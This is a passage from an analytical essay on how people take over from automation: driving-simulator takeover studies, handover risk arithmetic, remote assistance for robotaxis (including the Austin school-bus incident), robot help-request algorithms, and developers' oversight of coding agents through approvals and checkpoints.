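Louw, Merat and Jamson, in *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, compared manual and automated driving in a desktop simulator with 16 people aged 19 to 26. Participants drove manually, watched the road while the car drove itself, or read aloud from a tablet while it drove. After a minute, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds away. At the same moment, the automation beeped and switched off.

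Nobody crashed, but drivers were slower to start steering and cornered harder after automation than in manual driving, whether they had been watching or reading. Cornering did not differ statistically significantly between watching and reading. Louw and colleagues concluded that physical control matters most. If so, telling drivers to keep watching would preserve less of the advantage of manual driving than one might hope.

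However, the drivers who had been watching had also taken their hands off the wheel. Manual drivers could steer as soon as the stationary vehicle appeared, while everyone else first had to move their hands back to the wheel. Part of the delay may therefore be the time needed to get ready rather than a loss of attention or skill. The automated periods also lasted only a minute, too short for anyone to become drowsy or build up trust as they might on a long drive.

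The cone experiment gave drivers time to get ready by issuing the request before the cones came into view.

| Average | Manual | After 4.5 minutes of automation | After 14 minutes of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left before the first cone when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |
| Highest speed | 18.0 m/s | 18.9 m/s | 18.9 m/s |

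After automation, drivers began steering at least as early as in manual driving, and possibly a little earlier. They also drove slightly faster and cornered slightly harder. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers slowed down while finding the accelerator and then sped up to catch the vehicle ahead.

Practice may have hidden some of the decline in driving performance caused by automation, because drivers can improve at a narrow course with each attempt. Everyone drove the manual baseline on their second pass through the cones and the automated drives on their third and fourth. The order of the two automated drives varied, but nobody drove manually after them for comparison.

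The longer automated period had a fairly clear effect on drivers' ability to switch off the automation. After 14 minutes, four of the 17 drivers failed at the first attempt, while nobody failed after 4.5 minutes. The four had to hold two buttons for 0.6 seconds and let go too soon. A simpler control might prevent this small lapse in procedural memory.

These experiments suggest that much of the disadvantage of a prompted takeover comes from asking people to get ready and deal with a hazard at the same time. Drivers may perform almost as well as in manual driving if the automation requests the takeover before the hazard needs attention. Otherwise, a driver with both hands already on the wheel has an advantage.

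### Leaving the person part of the work

According to Lu and colleagues, Flemisch and others argue that automated driving has an "uncanny valley", where intermediate levels of automation may be more hazardous than the highest levels. The danger comes from systems that do all the driving but require the driver to monitor them.

Adaptive cruise control is also an intermediate level of automation, but the driver still steers throughout. The 15 drivers who used it in the follow-up avoided the obstacle. The hazard of intermediate levels may therefore depend less on how much the machine does than on whether the person still has an active part in the task. Fifteen drivers are too few to establish this, but it fits Endsley and Kaber's 1999 finding that people recovered less well from a failure when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

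Being involved does not always improve performance. In a 2004 experiment, Kaber and Endsley varied the level of automation in a simulated control task and how much of the time it was on. People performed best with a low level of automation. Intermediate levels improved their situation awareness but not their performance or workload. They did better at a second task, monitoring a gauge, when the automation was on for more of the time.

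A designer therefore cannot expect the middle of the range to combine the advantages of both ends. Long automated periods may benefit an operator with several duties, but a driver's main duty is to attend to the road. The attention that automation frees is useful to a driver only if some of it goes to traffic, and much of it may go to a phone.

### Scheduled returns to manual control

A designer can temporarily return the whole task to the person instead of dividing it permanently. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether this helps people monitor automation afterwards. As in the 1993 complacency experiment, participants in a flight simulation did other tasks by hand while they also had to catch engine faults that the automation missed.

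The experiment lasted three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. In the comparison groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

During the first 40 minutes of automation, all the groups were poor at detecting its failures. After the 10 minutes of manual control, both groups that had taken over the task detected significantly more failures than before. This suggests that regularly scheduled manual control can help, even without a system that measures how well each person is monitoring.

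The manual period may have reminded people what a fault looked like, reduced their trust in the automation, or broken the monotony. Designers need to know which, because a practice fault might reduce trust, and a short break might relieve monotony, without a transfer of control. The experiment also left at most 40 minutes to observe the benefit, so a nuclear operator or an airline could not use it to decide how many manual periods are enough each week.

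The benefit applies most directly to supervision, because these people had to notice failures unprompted. Someone answering a takeover request has less need to detect the fault but may still benefit from having used the controls recently. Bainbridge's short manual period in each shift could help in both situations. It would also add planned handovers, which carry some risk, though the operator can choose a quiet moment for them.

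### A simple risk model

Whether intermittent intervention is safer overall depends on how often handovers happen as well as how often they fail. Let m be the rate of serious errors under manual control and a the rate of serious errors that the automation causes by itself. The automation hands over at a rate r, and each handover has a probability p of failing and causing a serious error. Failed handovers then occur at an average rate of r × p, so intermittent intervention is safer when

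a + r × p < m

The break-even value of p is (m − a)/r. If handovers fail more often than that, continuous control is safer.

In this example with invented figures, 1,000 hours of manual control lead to 1 serious error, while the same period of automation causes 0.2 and includes 4 handovers. The break-even p is (1 − 0.2)/4 = 0.2, so intermittent intervention is safer if fewer than one handover in five fails. If one in ten fails, failed handovers add 0.4 serious errors, for a total of 0.6.

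Now suppose engineers improve the automation so that it hands over only once per 1,000 hours. People get less practice, and the chance that they fail rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Invented case, per 1,000 hours | Handovers (r) | Chance of failure (p) | Failed handovers | All serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous control | 0 | – | 0 | 1.0 |
| Frequent handovers | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rare handovers | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
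| Rare handovers, more disuse | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Each handover is now three times as likely to fail, but there are only a quarter as many, so failed handovers drop from 0.4 to 0.3. So Bainbridge may be right that better automation leaves people less able to take over, even if the system as a whole becomes safer. But if p rose to 0.5, failed handovers would increase, although the total would still be lower than under continuous control.

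p can rise even when people are as good at taking over as before. Suppose that three of the original four handovers were planned motorway exits, each with a 0.02 chance of failure, and the fourth was a sudden one with a 0.34 chance. The average is 0.1. If engineers automate the exits, only the sudden handover remains and p rises to 0.34, but the change prevents only 0.06 of the 0.4 expected failures. Engineers who want to reduce risk should therefore begin with the handovers that contribute most to it, which may not be the most common ones.

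The model treats all serious errors as equally severe, an assumption that can change the answer. If a failed handover does three times as much harm as the average serious error in manual driving, the frequent handovers in the example cause harm equivalent to 1.2 manual errors instead of 0.4. Adding the automation's own 0.2 brings the total to 1.4. The total for rare handovers is 1.1, so both are worse than continuous control. A failed takeover at 130 km/h may well be more severe than an average driving error, while one in a slow traffic jam may be less severe.

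The manual and automated error rates also have to be measured under the same conditions. Carmakers usually introduce automation on motorways, which are easier to drive on than city streets. If people make only 0.4 serious errors per 1,000 hours on those motorways, the automated rate has to be lower than that, not just lower than the manual average for all roads. In the example, it would not be lower with either frequent or rare handovers.

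The formula covers only the hours in which the automation is available, but lack of practice can make manual driving worse in the remaining hours. Suppose a person uses the automation, with frequent handovers, for 800 of every 1,000 hours and drives by hand for the other 200. If their manual driving is as good as before, they average 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 serious errors. If lack of practice raises their manual error rate from 1 to 1.5, the average rises to 0.78. That is still lower than the rate of 1 for someone who always drives by hand, but a study that counted only failed handovers would miss the increase.

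Failures that the automation does not detect belong in a, because they never lead to a takeover request. This is where supervision differs most from intermittent intervention. If the automation mishandles one dangerous event per 1,000 hours without warning, and supervisors miss 28% of such events, as on the Chalmers track, there will be 0.28 serious errors per 1,000 hours from this cause. With nobody watching, the figure would be close to 1. Experiments in which prompted drivers do well therefore do not show that drivers can safely look away in a Level 2 car. The 28% is only an illustration, since it comes from one staged event, and supervisors may miss a larger share as dangerous events become rarer.

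The same approach can show whether scheduled manual periods are worthwhile. The rare-handover case had 0.3 failed handovers per 1,000 hours. Ten planned returns to manual driving over that time, each with a 0.002 chance of failing, would add 0.02. If the practice lowers p from 0.3 to 0.2, failed handovers fall to 0.22 in total. An hour of manual driving at each return would add about 0.008 serious errors, which still leaves a clear gain. If p improved less, the planned returns might add more failures and errors than they prevent. The calculation also assumes the person is free to respond rather than busy with another machine.

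It is hard to measure p because serious errors are rare. If manual control led to 0.01 serious errors per 1,000 hours and the automation caused 0.002, four handovers over the same period would give a break-even p of 0.002, or one in 500. To show with 95% confidence that p was lower, a company would need about 1,500 takeovers without a serious error. The 33 prompted takeovers in the Chalmers follow-up are far too few, and takeovers by trained test drivers would be poor evidence of how ordinary motorists perform.

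## What happens when one person answers for many machines?

Most of the people described so far had one machine to take over. A remote worker for a robotaxi company helps one car after another and has not been following any of them when a request arrives, so the worker starts out of the loop every time and has seconds to build situation awareness from camera images. The company also needs enough workers, because a worker helping one car cannot answer another.

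### Giving advice and driving from a distance

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how remote workers help their self-driving vehicles. All seven refused to disclose how often the workers help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Six wrote that their workers provide remote assistance and never drive, while Tesla also allows remote driving. Aurora, one of the six, wrote that its driverless lorries act on a remote worker's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026).

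| Company | Can a remote worker drive the vehicle? | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

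Waymo's system works like a call centre. When a car meets something ambiguous, its software sends a request to a free agent trained in that kind of question. The agent looks at the scene and answers, the software decides whether to use the answer, and the agent returns to the pool. Waymo's letter to Markey puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", and the car keeps control of its driving throughout. The software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars and do not watch the cars between requests.

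Tesla's operators can also give advice, change a car's route or nudge it a short distance. If that fails, they may take direct control. According to Tesla's letter, they can do this only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Tesla argues that direct control lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or an employee to arrive.

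Connection delay matters much more when an operator drives a car remotely than when they only advise it. If a signal takes 150 milliseconds each way, the operator sees the road as it was 150 milliseconds ago, and the command takes another 150 to arrive. In those 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and nearly 9 metres at 65 mph, before counting the operator's reaction time. An agent who tells a stationary car that a parked lorry is not going to move can be a second late without doing harm.

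Markey's office nevertheless treats the delays as a serious risk for remote assistance too, arguing that a car in sudden danger may need guidance at once. Waymo wrote that the car has to avoid collisions by itself, without remote assistance. If that is true, a quarter-second delay should seldom matter. It matters more whether the car can tell when a remote assistant's answer is wrong.

### Tesla's crashes under remote control

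Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes them using Tesla's filings with the US road-safety regulator.

| Date and place | Why the operator stepped in | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
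| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car was stuck in a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

The two Austin cars each had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The monitors could have seen the fence or the barricade directly, while the remote operator had to rely on cameras and could not feel the kerb under the tyres. The controllers in Wickens and Kessel's experiments relied partly on what they felt through the stick, and a remote driver loses much of that information.

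Crash reports don't show how often remote driving goes wrong. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out interventions that ended safely. Tesla has not disclosed how many times its operators have taken control, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

One concern in the reports is that remote driving accounts for three of the 22 crashes that Tesla had reported for its automated cars. That is a large share for a small amount of driving if operators take control only in rare cases, as Tesla wrote. But operators take over in awkward places where the software has already got stuck, so they would probably have more minor crashes per mile than the software even if they drove equally well. The speed limit also seems to limit the damage, since a car at 9 mph has only about a fiftieth of the energy it would have at 65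 mph.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the way. Waymo wrote in February that it had never used the tool outside training. If advice is not enough, its cars have to wait for someone to come and move them, which can also be dangerous. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a police officer in Austin who had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo.

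### The school bus in Austin

Remote assistance can fail even when the car keeps control. The clearest example comes from NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required traffic in both directions to stop. An oncoming Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop.

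Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The software had therefore acted correctly before it consulted a human agent, whose answer reversed that action. NTSB's account does not explain why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor view of the bus or pressed the wrong button. Four other vehicles had driven past by then, and an agent who saw them might have concluded that the signals were off.

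The question itself may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" could be the answer to either. The agent also had to classify something in a picture, whereas a driver approaching the bus would have to decide whether it was safe and legal to pass, and would probably look for children at the kerb. The agent could answer without considering any of this, or even knowing that the car would move off after a "No". Endsley and Kiris found a similar loss of understanding in people who left decisions to a machine.

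Narrow questions are quick to answer, easy to check afterwards and less likely to confuse an agent who has just been helping a car in another city. Waymo measures its agents on both speed and accuracy. An agent who had to describe the whole scene would need much longer, and other cars would have to wait. A better compromise might be to include the consequence in the question, for example "The car will pass this bus. Is that safe?" One incident cannot show whether the agent would have answered this correctly.

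Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' claim that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice. The objection is fair, though the claim may hold for some kinds of advice. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is blocking, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. It is much harder for the car to reject a wrong answer when it requested help with something its software could not resolve.

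It could still avoid relying on the answer completely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software thinks there is a 90% chance that the signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.16

or about one in six. That is far too high for a car to drive past a bus that is picking up children. If the software had started at 50%, the chance after a "No" would be 2%. A car that combined the answer with its own evidence in this way would stay where it was in the first case, or ask a second agent. Mistakes in the other direction cost little, because a car that waits unnecessarily for a parked bus loses only a minute or two.

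Two other explanations suggested by Markey's office look less likely. One is that the agent had no US driving licence. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this one was in Michigan. The other is that a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. The usual delay from a US centre is about 150 milliseconds, and the bus stood there long enough for six vehicles to pass it, so the delay would have had to be far longer than usual.

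Remote assistance was only part of the problem. Austin school district officials reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software, but at least two more incidents followed in January. Human drivers also break these laws, as five did that morning on East Oltorf Street.

### How many machines can one person serve?

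In 2003, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate, which they called fan-out. Let N be the neglect time, meaning how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and I the interaction time, meaning how long a person then needs to spend on it. One person can serve at most

(N + I) / I

machines. If a robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after ten of them.

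Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars, each car makes one request every two hours, and each request takes an agent one minute. N is then 119 minutes and I is 1 minute, so one agent can serve 120 cars. On average, the fleet keeps 25 agents busy.

Exactly 25 agents would not be enough. Requests arrive irregularly, so the company would sometimes need more than 25, and the agents would never have the spare time to clear the resulting queue. If the cars make requests independently, the number of agents needed at a given moment varies around 25 with a standard deviation of 5, so 35 agents would be enough about 98% of the time. People also need breaks. May Mobility gives its workers ten minutes off for every 75 they work, and at that rate a company would need about 40 people on shift to keep 35 at their desks.

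The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how much help Waymo's cars get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of staff time a week. Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so agents can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average trip. The true figure may be far lower, because agents have idle time and other duties, such as dealing with the police after a crash. The limit also does not show how often agents step in, since 1.8 minutes could cover one long problem or ten short questions.

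Better software changes both N and I. Motional reports in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars have become better at driving round them. As software handles more of the simpler problems, agents get fewer requests, but the remaining ones may take longer to understand. If the number of requests halves and each one takes twice as long, the company needs as many people as before.

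The formula leaves out the cost of switching. An agent who has just finished with one car has to work out where the next one is and what is happening around it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, a paper on how robots should call for help, define the burden on the person as

B = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches of control between person and robot, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the time the person spends actually controlling the robot. If a person takes over ten times for two actions each, with a switch at the start and end of each turn, the burden is 20L + 20. If they take over twice for ten actions each, it is 4L + 20. They do the same amount of useful work in both cases, but if each switch takes as long as five actions, the first arrangement costs 120 units of time and the second costs 40.

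If each agent in the invented fleet needs 30 seconds to understand a new scene before a minute of useful work, the fleet keeps an average of 37.5 agents busy instead of 25. A manager could save money by pressing agents to understand the scene faster, but an agent who skips this step is more likely to give a wrong answer.

### The San Francisco power failure

These calculations assume that cars request help independently of one another. In December 2025, however, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stalled in junctions and blocked emergency vehicles, and the mayor asked for their removal, according to School Bus Fleet.

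Waymo said at the time that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The power failure caused a burst of these requests, and the backlog delayed some of the answers. The requests were individually reasonable but became a problem because so many cars encountered the same unfamiliar situation at once.

Suppose a similar event makes the invented fleet send ten times as many requests, so that each car sends one every 12 minutes of driving. The company would need 250 agents to answer them all promptly. If it has 70, they can answer 70 requests a minute while 250 arrive, so the queue grows by 180 cars in the first minute. It then grows more slowly, because waiting cars don't send new requests. Within an hour or so it levels off with about 2,160 of the 3,000 cars waiting, each for about 31 minutes.

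On an ordinary day, 70 agents would have been nearly three times as many as this company needed. Tripling the staff again would still leave it short during the surge, and most of those people would have nothing to do for the rest of the year. (The example assumes that every car has to wait for its answer. If cars resolve most requests by themselves, as Waymo's normally do, the queue is much shorter.)

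A company can also reduce the number of requests. If a hundred cars send the same question, a supervisor could answer it once for the whole fleet, for example by telling every car to treat dark lights as four-way stops without sending a request. This is much faster, but a single mistake would affect every car. The company could also answer requests from cars blocking a junction before those from cars parked at the kerb. Zoox's letter says the company monitors how busy its remote workers are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, calls in more workers or moves requests to another centre. Moving requests helps if a fire closes one centre, but not if every centre is at capacity.

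The usual fallback is for the car to stop, which also becomes less safe when many cars do it. Other drivers can get round one car that waits at a junction for 30 minutes, but hundreds of stopped cars can keep a fire engine from reaching a fire. A company that tests this minimal risk manoeuvre one car at a time may therefore underestimate the harm it causes. A stalled car should at least be able to clear the junction before it waits, even if no operator answers.

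### When should a robot call for help?

With a limited number of people, the rule for when a machine requests help matters a good deal. Robotics researchers have compared several such rules in imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task by copying a person. The person takes control when the robot struggles, and the robot learns from the correction.

In the HG-DAgger method, the person supervises the robot and decides when to step in. The other methods leave this decision to the robot. SafeDAgger estimates how far the robot's next action would differ from the person's. It calls the person when the estimate is above a threshold and returns control to the robot as soon as the estimate drops below it. Control can pass back and forth repeatedly when the estimate hovers near the threshold.

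LazyDAgger uses two thresholds for the estimated difference between the robot's action and the person's. The robot calls for help when the difference rises above the higher threshold, and takes back control only when the difference falls below the lower one. The gap keeps control from switching back and forth rapidly, just as a thermostat keeps a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. While the person is in control, the software can compare the robot's proposed action with what the person actually does instead of relying on an estimate.

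Hoque and colleagues tested LazyDAgger on a robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up and fold it into a triangle, with a person available to help. They ran ten trials with each method.

| Method | Successes | Switches of control | Actions by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 |

With LazyDAgger, the person did slightly more work than with SafeDAgger, but in fewer, longer turns. SafeDAgger often took control back before the person had got the cloth past the difficult stage. By the burden formula, LazyDAgger is easier for the person whenever a switch takes longer than about 0.28 of an action, which is nearly always. In two of the three standard simulations, however, it reduced the burden only if a switch took longer than about four or eight actions, so frequent short turns can be better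 when switching is very quick.

Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot did not call for help when it should have. A better rule for ending an intervention cannot prevent this kind of failure.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) later argued in *ThriftyDAgger* that the difference between the robot's action and the person's is a poor guide to danger. A robot arm can safely take a different path from a person's through empty space, but a tiny difference can make it fail to grip an object. Their method calls for help in two situations. The first is an unfamiliar scene, which the software detects by training several copies of the robot's program on different samples of the data and measuring how much they disagree. The second is a familiar scene in which the robot's estimated chance of finishing the task is low. The person chooses roughly how often to be interrupted, and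 the software uses the robot's past experience to set thresholds that match that rate.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder.

| Method | Success alone after training | Success with help available | Interventions per successful attempt with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only, no interventions | 24 of 100 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 4.00 |
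| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.73 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |

When help was available, LazyDAgger did worse than SafeDAgger, the opposite of the result with the cloth. With only 20 attempts each, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to judge a method by how rarely it interrupts people. ThriftyDAgger needed both of its tests. It succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts without the test for unfamiliar scenes and 18 of 20 without the test for a low chance of success.

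In the experiment most relevant to remote assistance, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With the methods where robots requested help, participants played a card-matching game until a request arrived. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots throughout.

| Method | Interventions | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
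| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People who only watched the three robots got fewer tasks done than people who played a game and responded to ThriftyDAgger's requests. Hoque and colleagues suggest this is because three robots are hard to monitor at once. The result is some of the better evidence that intermittent intervention can work better than constant supervision when one person is responsible for several machines. But the requests had to be well timed, because the robots completed fewer tasks with SafeDAgger's frequent requests than under constant supervision.

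The experiment was small, and the researchers were testing their own method. The robots could wait for help without harm, unlike a car in a junction, and they needed far more help than a robotaxi does. People using ThriftyDAgger were controlling a robot for about half of the session, so by the fan-out formula one person could have served at most about six robots. The ranking of the methods may carry over to other machines better than the numbers do.

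ThriftyDAgger's limit on interruptions would not have solved the problem in San Francisco. The algorithm sets its thresholds from situations the robots have already encountered. A city without traffic lights would be unfamiliar to all of them, so they would all request help at once. A company could raise the thresholds until the number of requests matched the number of agents on duty, but the cars would then request help less often at a time when they were more likely to be wrong.

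## Does the same problem arise with software agents?

A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that reads files, edits code and runs commands. Say a developer uses one to move an online shop's payments to a new software library. It works for two hours, changes 60 files and then stops because two tests still fail. The old and new libraries round refunds differently, and the agent prompts the developer, who has been in meetings, to choose which rounding to use. If the agent gets stuck again, the developer has to finish the job by hand.

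When a software agent asks the developer to make a choice, it hands over one decision, as a robotaxi does when it asks a human operator a question. A developer who has to finish the agent's job takes over the whole task. In both cases the developer starts out of the loop.

### What carries over from cars and plants

This developer knows what they asked for but not what the agent did, which seems to be typical. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent. (Anthropic used its own models to classify the sessions, and could not measure what became of the code afterwards.)

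People also get the hard cases. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another study of the company's own product. Many of the stops were routine. In 35% of them Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague request, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. A better agent would still have to ask the user some of these questions, because only the user knows what they want.

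OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers harder work, done by the company's own researchers with its own agents. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4 to 8 hours. These estimates don't show how long the agent ran. An automated classifier judged which tasks succeeded. The figure counts a one-line correction the same as an intervention that saved the task, and it leaves out failed tasks, including any in which a person tried to take over and couldn't. Still, it suggests that handovers are routine on long tasks.

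The evidence on lack of practice is the weakest. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and predicts that experts who only oversee them will become beginners again, but he argues by analogy and offers no measurements. The Polish colonoscopy study measured performance, but in another profession, and its result could have other causes. A developer who reads and corrects an agent's code all day also still practises part of the skill, unlike an operator watching steady dials.

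Runs of several hours were still rare in Anthropic's data. The median stretch of work between a user's message and the next stop was about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. OpenAI's researchers now delegate far more. By mid-August, their agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Many researchers must therefore have several agents to keep track of and lose time switching between them, as someone responsible for several robots does.

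### What differs when the work can wait

Most software work avoids the main problem in the driving experiments, which was too little time. A car on a motorway has to hand over within seconds, but a half-finished payments program can sit on a disk all weekend. The developer can spend half an hour studying the work before taking over, as Bainbridge's operators did before a shift, or longer. They can also discard the agent's changes and start again from a saved version.

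The developer can also read exactly what happened, since the agent's tools can record every command and every changed line, but few people seem to use the whole record. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Only 20% said they logged or audited the agent's actions. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

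Another AI tool may not make the reading easier. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants studied pieces of code with or without an AI assistant and then answered four questions about each. With the assistant, they understood the code no better and reacted 11.2% more slowly in a secondary reaction test, a sign that they had less attention to spare. The delay persisted after they stopped using the assistant. Their ratings of the workload did not differ significantly, so they had apparently not noticed the extra effort.

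A bigger difference from the earlier cases is that the developer may never have known how the code works. Bainbridge's operators had run their plants by hand, and the driver of an automated car has driven for years, but a developer can be responsible for a program that nobody wrote by hand. In a small survey reported in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), 12 of 21 experienced engineers named the erosion of their understanding of the code as a leading concern. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, found that their oversight begins as early as configuration and planning. A developer who has worked through a plan with the agent knows at least the outline of the result.

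Users who know the subject appear to recover better when a session goes wrong. Anthropic found that among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, such as repeated errors or failed tests, 4% of those with novice users reached a verified success, compared with 15% of those with experts. Novices also gave up without writing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but a Claude model rated each user's expertise from the transcript of the same session, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made its user look like a novice.

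### Approving every step

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, which in principle keeps the person in the loop throughout. But users turn this off more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%.

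Anthropic takes this as a change of strategy: experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That may be right, but interruptions could rise even if nobody watched more closely, because a user who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing one and has less need to interrupt. The most experienced users are also unusual. The data covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by mid-February takes about five a day. Also, not every interruption prevents a failure. In 32% of them the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Judging how well users monitor the agent would require knowing how many errors passed without an interruption.

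Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and Neville Moray's objection to talk of complacency applies here too. But the company also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

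These figures come from a company defending its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline over a session fits the 1993 complacency experiment, in which people with other work to do stopped checking a system that had been consistently reliable.

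Wu and colleagues had no product to defend, but their survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample. Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents it was 67%, not a significant difference. Careful code review is therefore little guarantee that someone will approve actions carefully. The two checks also catch different problems, since a command that deletes customer records leaves no trace in the finished code.

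Knowing of a security or privacy problem involving agents did not make respondents more careful either. Of those who knew of one, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more problems.

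### Checkpoints

A person can instead review the work at intervals. How far apart the checks should be depends on what a check costs and how often the agent goes wrong. Let each of the agent's steps take a minute, let a check take c minutes, and let q be the chance that a step contains an error that spoils whatever follows. With a check every k steps, checking costs c/k minutes per step. An error is on average half an interval old when the person finds it, so rework costs about qk/2 minutes per step, as long as errors are rare. The total is smallest when

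k = √(2c/q)

If each step takes one minute, a check takes two minutes, and one step in a hundred goes wrong, the best interval between checks is 20 steps. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the best interval only doubles, to 40 steps. Approving every step would take two minutes of checking for each minute of work.

This assumes that the person finds the error at the check and that redoing the work repairs the damage. Neither holds for an email to ten thousand customers, which somebody has to approve before it goes out. Such actions seem uncommon. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents running on its models to be irreversible. If the software could identify those actions and request approval only for them, people would see far fewer prompts and might read them properly.

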